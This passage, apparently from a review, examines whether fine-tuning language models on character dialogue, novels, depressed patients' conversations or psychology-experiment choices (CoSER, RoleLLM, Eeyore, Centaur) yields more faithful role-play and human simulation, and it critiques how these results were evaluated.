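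Each figure had about 1,600 scenes, or roughly 750,000 words. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each figure's scenes, which took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

Fewer than 100 of each figure's training scenes were "protective". In these scenes, someone repeatedly asks the figure about things a person of that time or background could not know, and the figure reacts with confusion. When an interviewer asked the model trained to play Beethoven how to write a sorting program in Python, it replied that it didn't understand the request. A version trained without the protective scenes answered the question. Shao and colleagues report that the confusion learned from these scenes carried over to new questions, so training did not require a separate scene for every modern invention.

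The models were tested by interview. ChatGPT wrote most of the questions, and GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 7 on memory, personality, values, stability and how well they avoided knowledge the figure should lack. The comparison models' prompts included a paragraph describing the figure. The trained models beat Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on the same LLaMA 7B, on everything except values, and scored about as well as GPT-3.5.

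That last result is less impressive than it sounds, since GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes, competed in the test and judged it. It may also have missed errors. When asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven said that his mother had supported him in his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. She died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he moved to Vienna. Shao and colleagues rightly present this answer as closer to a real person's than the rival models' vaguer ones, but its vividness doesn't show that it is accurate.

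The weak score for values fits a later finding in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) that character fine-tuning can make a model play a role fluently while changing surprisingly little about what it internally treats as true. The training also generalised less than one would expect if the model held the character's beliefs.

*Beyond Profile* (2025) applied a more elaborate version of single-character training to the Chinese writer Lu Xun, combining further pre-training with fine-tuning on question answering and style transfer. The resulting model outperformed the baselines at reproducing his language and understanding his opinions. Both studies are good evidence that training improves the portrayal of the trained figure, but they don't show whether it helps with new roles, because no model had to play anyone else.

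### Ten characters held back

The RoleLLM project tested new roles. Wang and colleagues trained one model on many characters, using a short description and some catchphrases to tell it whom to play each time. Most of the training examples were ordinary requests, such as counting the items in a list, with answers that GPT-4 had written in each character's voice. GPT-4's prompt included five relevant exchanges from the film or television script to help it with the voice.

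GPT-3.5 generated questions and answers about the characters' lives from segments of each script, and rated how complete or factual each question was. The researchers kept only the highest-rated pairs and removed near-duplicates. The full dataset contains about 148,000 answers to general requests and 20,000 about particular characters.

In one test, ten English-speaking characters were held back and LLaMA 7B was trained on the others. The table shows how much the wording of each model's answers for those ten overlaps with the reference answers. Alpaca is included to show the effect of ordinary instruction tuning on the same base model.

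| Model | Style | Accuracy | Knowledge of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 13.2 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 23.2 | 35.3 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained on RoleLLM data | 41.3 | 41.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 60.2 | 53.2 | 29.9 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved style and somewhat improved accuracy on characters the model had never trained on, but it did not improve knowledge of them. The model's knowledge score was 38.1 for characters that were in the training data, so it had learned facts about those characters only. Wang and colleagues call this intuitive, and it is hard to see how learning facts about Jack Sparrow could have taught the model facts about Hannibal Lecter.

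A model can also score well on style while answering poorly. When asked which ingredients of a recipe could be washed off, the trained model, playing Jack Torrance from *The Shining*, replied that garlic cloves "got a stinger" and refused to touch them without gloves. Wang and colleagues present this reply as an example of Torrance's rudeness.

### Real dialogue from 771 novels

Wang and colleagues took the dialogue for CoSER from books instead of having a model write it. The dataset covers 17,966 characters in 771 well-known novels and contains 29,798 conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided the books into episodes, extracted the conversations and wrote profiles, motives and descriptions of the setting. The spoken lines are always the novelist's. Claude took some of the actions and inner thoughts from the book and inferred others from context, so the data described as "authentic" is partly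 Claude's interpretation.

Each training example assigns the model one character in one conversation. The prompt contains the setting and the character's profile and motive. Training makes that character's lines more probable and uses the other characters' lines only as context. Wang and colleagues varied the wording and layout of the prompts and left inner thoughts out of half the examples. They also mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data to preserve the model's other abilities.

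The researchers trained LLaMA 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 90% of the books. They then tested the models by having them act out scenes from the last tenth of each book. Half the scenes came from books in the training set, though the models had not trained on those scenes, and half came from the remaining books.

| Model | Scenes from training books | Scenes from held-out books |
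|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 51.76 | 54.22 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.12 | 56.77 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 54.05 | 56.94 |
| CoSER 70B | 57.37 | 60.75 |
| GPT-4o | 58.54 | 60.46 |

All five models did better on the held-out books, probably because those scenes were easier, so it is more useful to compare each CoSER model with the LLaMA model it started from. Training added 4.4 points on familiar books and 2.5 on held-out ones for the small model, and 3.3 and 3.8 for the large one. Scores vary by a point or two between runs, so the difference between the two sizes is uncertain, but both models' gains on held-out books look real.

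CoSER 8B also outscored the untuned 8B model with other judges. Its lead was 7 points when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge and 9 when DeepSeek-V3 was, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. Human raters gave CoSER 8B 4.6 out of 10 and the untuned model 3.6.

Most of the gain came from more human-like behaviour and better fidelity to the character, while the quality of the storyline hardly changed. An example in *ACTOR* illustrates the difference, though it compares CoSER 8B with an untuned Qwen model, not with LLaMA. In a scene about the design of a dome, Qwen has a character named Tommaso address himself by name, and then both characters declare their shared purpose and shake hands in nearly identical words. CoSER 8B avoids the repetition and has someone ask about the shape of the dome, but its conversation later drifts into general reassurance too.

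### Training on what characters think

The inner thoughts in CoSER can be used to test Fischer's argument that training on records of speech alone could never give a model a consistent mind. Wang and colleagues compared their regular models with versions trained without inner thoughts. In the fairest comparison, none of the models wrote thoughts during the test.

| Model size | Untuned | Trained without thoughts | Trained with thoughts |
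|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 51.97 | 54.38 | 54.65 |
| 70B | 53.12 | 55.34 | 57.32 |

Training on spoken lines alone helped both models, contrary to what one would expect from Fischer's argument. Adding thoughts to the training data roughly doubled the gain for the large model, even though it wrote no thoughts in this test, but made almost no difference for the small one. When the models did write thoughts before speaking, the versions trained on thoughts scored higher at both sizes, by 2.2 and 3.0 points, but the other versions had not been trained on that format.

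One of Wang and colleagues' case studies suggests that training on characters' thoughts may help a model portray emotions they hide. In scenes with Cersei Lannister, a queen in *A Game of Thrones*, CoSER 70B reproduced her suppressed anger from the original, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave her the arrogance of a stock villain. A character who hides her anger says little that reveals it, so a model that learns only from speech has less evidence of it.

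### Staying in character for sixty turns

Training on finished conversations prepares a model less well for long chats than for short ones. During training, the model continues only from correct lines, but in use it continues from its own earlier replies, so any reply that is out of character becomes part of the text that shapes the next one.

Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model hold whole conversations, scoring them for consistency and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2025 method of this kind with ordinary fine-tuning and with the paper's own method. All three methods started from Qwen2.5-7B and used the same data, mostly from CoSER. At test time, the models received a summary of about 100 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of the full profile of about 2,000.

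Their method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model twice. One copy, the student, sees only the summary and writes a reply. The other copy, the teacher, sees the full profile and calculates how probable each possible next word would have been at every point in that reply. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The amount to be corrected is

L = Σₖ [(1 − αₖ) D(S‖T) + αₖ D(T‖S)]

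Here S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position k, and D measures the mismatch between them. D(S‖T) is large when the student assigns probability to words that have almost none under the teacher, so reducing it concentrates the student's probability on the teacher's most likely words. D(T‖S) is large when the student assigns too little probability to words that are plausible under the teacher, so reducing it keeps the replies varied.

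The choice between them depends on αₖ, which is low where the teacher's probabilities concentrate on a few words and high where they are spread out. If Sherlock Holmes has just said "my dear", the full profile makes "Watson" close to certain, and the student should learn that near-certainty. After "Good morning", dozens of continuations would suit him.

Xu and colleagues measured how well replies matched the character's profile after 10 turns and after 60. The score fell from 82 to 60 with ordinary fine-tuning, from 86 to 74 with reinforcement learning, and from 88 to 83 with self-distillation. Fine-tuned models therefore match their roles less closely as a conversation goes on, much as prompted models do, and training on long conversations slows this decline.

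The researchers also tested characters who were not in the training data, some from familiar genres and others from genres they had held out. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the training time on eight H100 processors.

| Method | New characters, familiar genres | New characters, new genres | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.93 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| Learning from a 72B model's answers | 3.19 | 3.07 | 12.8 |
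| Reinforcement learning | 3.25 | 3.10 | 38.5 |
| Self-distillation | 3.44 | 3.32 | 18.6 |

Models scored only 0.08 to 0.15 points lower on new characters from familiar genres than on characters in the training data, and 0.17 to 0.29 points lower on characters from new genres. Scores dropped most with reinforcement learning in both cases, perhaps because it had adapted the model more closely to the training characters. Reinforcement learning still scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on every kind of character, but training took nine times as long. The researchers ran each method once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

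Another reinforcement learning method tries to make the model use its character profile more. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which an untuned Qwen2.5-7B is given a detailed profile of a Dr. Selene Orrick and writes a fluent reply that suits the scene but contains hardly anything specific to her. The method strengthens the training signal on words that depend on the role when a reply succeeds, and reduces the penalty on those words when it fails. A model that learns to use its profile more could in principle do so with any profile, including an obscure character's.

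### Gains that come from the teacher or the judge

In a talk about CoSER, Wang and colleagues point out that training on datasets written by larger models is knowledge distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. The RoleLLM data gave a publicly downloadable model some of GPT-4's ability to imitate characters' voices. But this imitation limits what the training can do for uncommon roles. If GPT-4 makes a ski-lift inspector sound like a generic engineer, a model trained on its answers will learn to do the same.

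Word-overlap scores make the problem worse, because they are higher when a model writes like the model that produced the references. In RoleLLM, Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA on the original script dialogue, and its average overlap score dropped from 16.9 to 8.1. They attribute the drop to noise in the scripts. Some of the drop may instead be due to the references, because GPT-4 wrote them and its imitations of characters do not read much like real film dialogue. CoSER, which uses the novelists' own words as references, found that training on real dialogue helps.

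People's preferences also did not match the overlap scores. For the ten unseen characters, prompted GPT-4 had a style score of 60.2 and the trained LLaMA had 41.3, but three graduate students preferred the trained model's answers 56% of the time.

A judge can have the same effect as a set of references. *PersonaArena* collected role-play episodes from several models, ranked them with its own automatic evaluation and kept the best 50. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the resulting 1,228 examples raised its score on unseen personas by about 22%, with gains on all eight qualities evaluated. That is a large gain from very little data, but the same evaluation chose the training examples and produced the final scores, so the model may partly have learned what this evaluation rewards. Human ratings or a different test would help show how much of the 22% reflects better role-play.

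Self-distillation is less exposed to this problem because the teacher is the same model as the student, with a longer prompt. Another model, GPT-5.1, did screen the practice conversations and rejected more than a quarter of them, but without the screening the main score fell only from 3.51 to 3.47.

### Comparing training with a better prompt

A fine-tuned model can look good simply because the model it is compared with had a poor prompt. Before training anything, Xu and colleagues measured how much Qwen2.5-7B improved when given a character's full profile instead of a summary. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overall score rose from 58.1 to 76.2, knowledge from 43.9 to 72.4, and personal history from 42.8 to 68.5. The score for basic identity, such as the character's name and job, rose only from 80.1 to 85.3, because the summary already covered it.

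The main comparison between training methods used the summary throughout and left out the untuned model, so it did not test whether training beats a longer prompt. The published figures allow a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues report that, with the summary, the model trained by ordinary fine-tuning achieved 71% of its performance with the full profile, and the self-distilled model achieved 86%. If they calculated these percentages from the main scores of 3.00 and 3.51, the two models scored about 4.2 and 4.1 with the full profile. In that case, adding the full profile to the prompt improved performance more than the best training method did, and once it was there, the choice between these two methods hardly mattered.

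In CoSER, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by repeating their test with the first three lines of each original conversation in place. The untuned LLaMA 70B's score rose from 55.5 to 62.8, twice the improvement from fine-tuning. Part of this rise is artificial, because the opening lines steer the scene towards the original conversation, which the judge uses as its reference. Fine-tuning still added 2.6 points to the 70B model's score and 5.8 to the 8B model's, so examples in the prompt do not make it redundant. For an obscure role, though, writing three good lines is far easier than collecting a training set.

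The gain also depends on the starting model. The RoleLLM data raised the average overlap score of LLaMA 7B, which had no chat training, from 16.9 to 36.2. The same kind of data raised the score of ChatGLM2, a Chinese model that could already hold a conversation, only from 40.3 to 45.7. The Chinese test had just five characters, but the smaller gain is what one would expect, because much of what early role-play training taught was how to converse, which newer models can already do.

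Judges disagreed on whether CoSER 70B beat the best prompted models of its day. Human raters ranked it first with 6.8 out of 10, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 also ranked it first, but DeepSeek-R1 ranked Claude first and GPT-4o ranked itself first. The prompted models in that study all date from 2024 or earlier, and prompted models have improved a great deal since, so an operator choosing between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one in late 2026 can't rely on the ranking.

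The stronger case for fine-tuning is that it can lower running costs. GPT-4o scored CoSER 8B slightly higher than the untuned LLaMA 70B, which is nearly nine times as large. A company whose users hold millions of conversations with one character would quickly recover the cost of training, but a researcher who needs 500 different farmers for one simulated election would not recover it. The company could save more by replacing a 2,000-token profile with a short summary. A fair comparison would give fine-tuning and prompting the same total budget for training, prompts and computing, but none of the CoSER, RoleLLM or self-distillation results comes from such a test.

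### Unseen does not mean obscure

The held-out characters in these studies were left out of the fine-tuning data, but the models' pre-training data very probably included most of the famous novels used. RoleLLM and CoSER drew even their held-out characters from famous works, and CoSER's test favours characters who appear in many episodes. Xu and colleagues took their unseen characters from CoSER. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) and *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also separate seen from unseen characters by book.

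This leaves two explanations for the gains on new characters. Training may help a model make better use of the prompt's description of a character, which would help with obscure roles too. Or it may make the model draw more on what it learned about famous characters in earlier training. CoSER 70B, for instance, was better than competing models at recalling well-known lines from the novels.

The second explanation may apply especially to self-distillation, which trains a student model to behave as if it had read a full profile when it has seen only a summary. This is possible for Sherlock Holmes because the model can fill in the missing details from his name alone. With an invented detective such as Edda Marsh, the same training could lead the model to guess details of her life and state them confidently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may lack enough material when a character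 is sparsely documented.

The 2023 survey instead proposed collecting data about the uncommon roles themselves. Character-LLM suggests that training on a particular person works, at least when a model can write 1,600 plausible scenes from an encyclopedia article. A ski-lift inspector has no such article, and a model that doesn't know the job would have to invent the scenes. The missing knowledge would have to come from sources such as interviews, work records or the recollections of people who have done the job. Once collected, it could go into the prompt rather than being used for fine-tuning.

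An easy first test would be to run CoSER 70B and the untuned LLaMA 70B on the matched profiles of known and unknown characters that Jun and colleagues wrote. If training helps only with the known characters, the gain depends mostly on their being well known. A harder test would add roles based on people in little-documented jobs, have others who do those jobs judge the portrayals, and give the prompted model the same facts as the trained one.

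## Does fine-tuning on human psychological data produce more realistic people?

In 2023, Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed fine-tuning on data collected from real people, rather than on novels and film scripts, whose characters are invented. Two projects come close to testing this. Eeyore is a small model trained on conversations with people who showed signs of depression, and it is meant to portray one patient at a time. Centaur is a large model trained on the choices of 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. It predicts what a participant will do next, which is a rather different skill from portraying a person.

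### Collecting depressed speech

*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompting can only make a simulated patient realistic to a limited degree, because developers train general models to be positive, supportive and safe. The team therefore collected conversations between people from Reddit threads about depression, transcripts of counselling videos on YouTube, recorded demonstrations of a counselling method, and supportive chats between crowd workers. Some speakers were describing their own lives and others were acting. A conversation qualified if it showed a core feature of depression, such as low mood or loss of interest, even if the speaker had no diagnosis. The team kept 3,042 of 5,618 conversations, partly to correct an excess of moderate and severe cases.

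GPT-4o then wrote a psychological profile for each conversation. The profile covers the speaker's background, situation and attitude to getting help. It also grades 18 symptoms from absent to severe, marks five distorted thought patterns as present or absent, and rates overall severity. Ten mental health experts tried an early version of the model. On their advice, the team removed ambiguous or redundant items and added marital status, past counselling and the severity of suicidal thoughts.

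Six experts checked a sample of the extracted traits and accepted 85.2% of them. More than half of the accepted traits were reasonable inferences rather than things the speaker had said. Much of each profile in this dataset is therefore GPT-4o's interpretation, although the patients' words are human.

The dataset also contains little data on less common kinds of patient. GPT-4o could estimate the speaker's age in about half of the conversations, and only 53 of those 1,543 speakers were 45 or older. Four speakers in the whole dataset were identifiably widowed. A depressed 80-year-old widower is therefore an uncommon role even in this dataset, although the 2023 proposal recommended collecting data for people like him.

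### How an altered profile makes a useful wrong answer

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on patients' actual replies, with each patient's profile in the prompt. After this stage, the average reply fitted 96.0% of the attributes in its profile in GPT-4o's ratings, but only 31.7% of replies fitted all of them.

To reduce these small errors, Liu and colleagues used preference training. For each pair of replies, they changed 30% of the attributes in a profile, then generated one reply from the true profile and one from the altered version. The usual method is to sample two replies to the same prompt, but the model already followed its profiles so well that those replies were hard to rank.

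Suppose the true profile lists severe insomnia and the altered one lists mild insomnia. When the therapist asks about sleep, the patient with the true profile might say he lies awake until four most nights, while the one with the altered profile might say he sleeps a bit badly. The second reply is fluent and would fit many depressed men, but it is wrong for this patient. A model trained on such pairs has to learn to play the particular patient in the prompt.

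The team kept a pair only if it passed two checks. First, GPT-4o scored each reply on how well it followed the profile that had produced it, and the reply from the true profile had to score higher. Second, the wrong reply had to be something the model might have said with the true profile, so the better reply's average probability per word fragment had to be less than twice the wrong one's. Of 4,778 pairs, 1,933 passed. Because the first check didn't score both replies against the true profile, it could pass pairs in which both fitted that profile, for example if the therapist asked about work and the alteration concerned sleep.

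For each pair, DPO then reduces this quantity:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability for the frozen starting copy, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. β controls how strongly training responds to a difference, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1. At the start the model and its frozen copy give the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and L is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket rises to 1.39 and L falls to 0.63.

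A second round of training used human preferences. Ten mental health professionals and senior psychology students chatted with the model and, at each turn, picked which of two replies seemed more like a real depressed person with the same profile. They had a clear preference in 82.0% of 317 comparisons, and the team trained on 250 of them.

### Fifteen experts and twelve profiles

Liu and colleagues compared Eeyore with two prompted simulators, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, both running on GPT-4o. All three received the same information from 12 profiles left out of training, four each for mild, moderate and severe depression. Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students chatted with each simulator and rated it from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Eeyore scored highest on all five, with its largest leads in avoiding polished, AI-like replies and expressing emotion subtly.

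This is the most direct support so far for the 2023 conjecture about psychological characters, since a small model trained on human conversations beat simulators built on a much larger one. But some of the differences were not statistically significant with so few raters. The team also didn't test Eeyore with one training stage removed, so it's unclear how much training on real speech and the preference pairs each contributed.

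Eeyore may also have led because its replies were shorter than those of both prompted simulators. GPT-4o can be about as brief as human actors in medical interviews, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. The experts rated individual portrayals, so the test doesn't show whether Eeyore's patients differ from one another more than prompted patients do.

The three systems scored almost the same on an automatic test, in which a language model interviewed each patient about its symptoms and rated how well the answers fitted the profile. For symptom severity, Eeyore averaged 4.29, Patient-Ψ 4.28 and Roleplay-doh 4.22, and no difference on any measure was significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the automatic test misses subtle differences. Another possible explanation is that all three systems conveyed the listed symptoms equally well and Eeyore's advantage lay mostly in how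 its patients talk.

*BIG5-CHAT* (2024) hints indirectly at which training stage matters. The project trained models to express the Big Five personality traits, then tested them on unseen conversational scenarios. Models trained with DPO expressed the intended traits better than prompted models did, while supervised fine-tuning alone seemed to miss some of the nuance. However, the researchers identified the traits in each reply with a classifier they had trained themselves, so the scores depend on what that classifier had learned to detect.

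### Ten million choices

Centaur's training data contain almost no conversation. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, then lists each tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed.

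The team trained Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts with a LoRA adapter, which added 0.15% more weights. Only the participants' responses counted in training, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters write instructions. Training took about five days on one GPU.

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A probability of 80% scores 0.22 and one of 50% scores 0.69, so lower is better. They compared Centaur with the untuned Llama and with cognitive models, which are mathematical models that psychologists build for one kind of task.

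| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first row comes from the tenth of participants whom the team left out of training. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the untuned Llama. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment. In the second row, participants flew on magic carpets instead of in spaceships, but the underlying task was the same. (Scores in different rows aren't comparable, since guessing is harder when there are more options.)

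The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Binz and colleagues gave each model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists normally fit a separate set to each person.

A prompt may also achieve some of what the training did. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a retrieved description of how one task works, with no training on human choices. The models fitted people's behaviour on that task about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not significant. The task was the one with the spaceships and magic carpets, a standard experiment on learning from rewards, and the result may not hold for other tasks.

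### Prediction without explanation

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, and many psychologists objected. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes. They say Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern as readily as the one people actually show.

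The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of the field is understanding, not prediction. Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

The objection matters less for role-play than for psychology, because a practice patient is useful if it behaves as patients do, whatever produces the behaviour. Orr and colleagues also point out that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, which suggests that it might just memorise the choices. But the adapter has only about 105 million trained weights, or about ten per choice, and memorising one group of participants would not by itself explain good predictions for new ones.

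The lack of mechanism becomes a practical problem when conditions change. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) praises the dataset but reports that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when given simple experimental changes or absurd instructions. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

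### Whether the model uses the experiment

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options. A model that learned these habits could score well at predicting choices without using any information about the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four of the tasks it predicts best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they left only the sequence of choices. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the full text in every case. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

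They also replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, and Centaur still predicted people's real choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript that followed showed the participant pressing other keys too. A good predictor should have concluded that this person was ignoring the order.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more detailed test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the text:

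R = (ln k − N_cut) / (ln k − N_full)

Here k is the number of options, ln k is the score from guessing, and N_full and N_cut are the model's scores with the full and the shortened text. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, R is 0.20 divided by 0.24, or about 0.83.

Deleting the instructions left an average R of 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding. Oh and Gobet then kept the layout of each trial but replaced its content with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing, and to −0.26 with only the history of choices. The models evidently needed information about what participants had seen and what had happened after each choice.

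The drop probably overstates how much the models needed it, because they had never trained on text full of vague phrases, and unfamiliar input can produce confident errors. A separate test still supports the same conclusion. When Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials, predictions changed in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's last answer, but hardly changed in one where the order was irrelevant.

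Binz and colleagues have since tested Centaur on more experiments that were not part of its training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants, and reported that Centaur's predictions on these unfamiliar tasks improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against the view that the model learned only the quirks of its training experiments, though Binz and colleagues did not present it as an answer to their critics.

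### When the model makes every choice itself

In most of these tests, the model sees what the participant did on every earlier trial and predicts only the next choice. But a simulated person, like a character in a long chat, has to continue from its own earlier choices.

For example, suppose a participant can choose between two slot machines. One pays out more often for 50 trials, then the other does, and the participant switches after trial 55. A model that always predicts the participant will repeat their last choice will be wrong only at the switch, so its predictions look excellent. But if the model plays on its own, it will stay with the first machine forever.

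*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur has a version of this problem. On a task like the one above, Centaur predicted choices better than the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B did. But when it made the choices itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own choices were closer to the expected pattern. The test shows that a model can predict choices well and still behave poorly when it makes them itself. It doesn't measure how far Centaur is from real participants, because the choices it was tested against came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people.

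Namazova and colleagues did use human data for two other tasks. One was the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Centaur did not do this when it played the task itself, although the task was in its training data. The other was a card-sorting test with a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not been trained on this test and made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

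Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Some of the disagreement may be because the two teams summarised the behaviour differently. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an estimate of exploration for each run. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the model picked the better option at each stage, which can show that a simulated player improves at the wrong times even when its total reward matches people's.

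Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur reproduced differences between people on the spaceship task. Some participants plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and some do a bit of both, and Centaur's runs included all three kinds of player. This is encouraging because prompting produces near-identical patients, but the result comes from only one task, and nobody chose which kind of player each run would be.

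### What a larger model adds

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, to test whether Centaur needed its 70 billion. They found that it didn't need that many for new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning improved Qwen3-0.6B's score from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better), close to the 0.524 of their own reproduction of Centaur. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters improved on this by only another 0.019. With a larger adapter, Qwen3-0.6B matched Centaur.

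Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on new ones. The largest model in each family did best on the new experiments. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an untuned Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.869. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had already noted in the *Centaur* preprint that an 8-billion-parameter version of the model generalised less well.

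A larger model with no special training may therefore be better for simulating people in an unfamiliar situation than a small one trained on human data. More data of the same kind would not help much. Oh and Gobet's largest model improved less each time the number of participants doubled, with the gain falling from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last. They did not vary the number of experiments, but they suspect that adding new kinds of experiments would help more.

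The model chosen for fine-tuning also matters. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study compared base models with versions trained to be assistants, to reason or to process images. The base model predicted human choices better in nearly every comparison. Instruction tuning worsened predictions by a small amount on average, 0.11 standard deviations, but the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Developers who fine-tune on human data may therefore be partly restoring realism that assistant training removed. Eeyore started from a chat model, so it may have begun with this disadvantage.

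### The average choice and the particular person

Suppose that 70% of people prefer a safe payment to a gamble. For a new participant's first choice, a good predictor assigns the safe payment a probability of 70%. If she then gambles ten times in a row, it might assign a probability of 90% to her gambling again. Its average score will be high, although its only information about her is that she has been gambling. An agent asked to play "a cautious accountant of 60" has a description of the person instead of a record of past choices.

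Binz and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help. They began each transcript in Psych-201 with a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any recorded diagnosis and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

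This result weakens the case for predicting an individual's choices from a demographic persona. However, the models could also see the participant's earlier choices, which may already have revealed most of what the description could add. A test using only each person's first choice would be closer to role-play. The models also had not been trained on descriptions paired with choices, which Psych-201 now makes possible.

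Oh and Gobet also point out that each participant in both datasets appears in only one experiment. A model trained on this data can learn how impatient people choose between payments and how people sort cards, but not whether impatient people sort cards badly. Portraying one person requires information about which habits go together.

### Training on survey answers

Surveys help with this because each respondent answers many questions. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) used the answers of 18,339 Americans to multiple-choice opinion poll questions. They represented each person and each question by a list of 16 numbers, rather than describing people by age or party. They chose the numbers so that multiplying a person's list by a question's list item by item and adding the results comes close to that person's answer.

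If two numbers described each respondent and each question, instead of 16, a respondent might be (0.5, 1.0) and a question about worry (0.6, 0.4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives (0.5 × 0.6) + (1.0 × 0.4) = 0.7. If "worry a little" counts as 0.5 and "not worry at all" as 1, this person probably worries little or not at all. Film services use the same technique to guess what a subscriber will like.

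Li and colleagues then trained a small add-on model to turn a person's 16 numbers into an artificial prefix for the language model, without changing the language model's own weights. The prefix steered the model's answers towards real opinions 57% to 77% better than the best alternative they tried. When they sorted the respondents into six groups by opinion, every group included people from a mix of demographic backgrounds, which helps explain why a demographic label is a poor guide to what one person thinks.

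Other projects fine-tune the language model itself. Oh and Gobet describe Socrates, a model trained on large social science surveys that include respondents' demographic details. The model predicted individual responses better after preference training on pairs of answers from different kinds of people than after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training also conveyed personality better in *BIG5-CHAT*.

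Personal data can be difficult to use for training. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) describes fine-tuning several models on essays by people who had also completed personality questionnaires. OpenAI's moderation rules on personal data prevented about 300 of the essays from being used to train GPT-3.5, and the researchers used the remaining 2,100 or so for every model. Such rules would presumably exclude a larger share of data about mental illness or crime.

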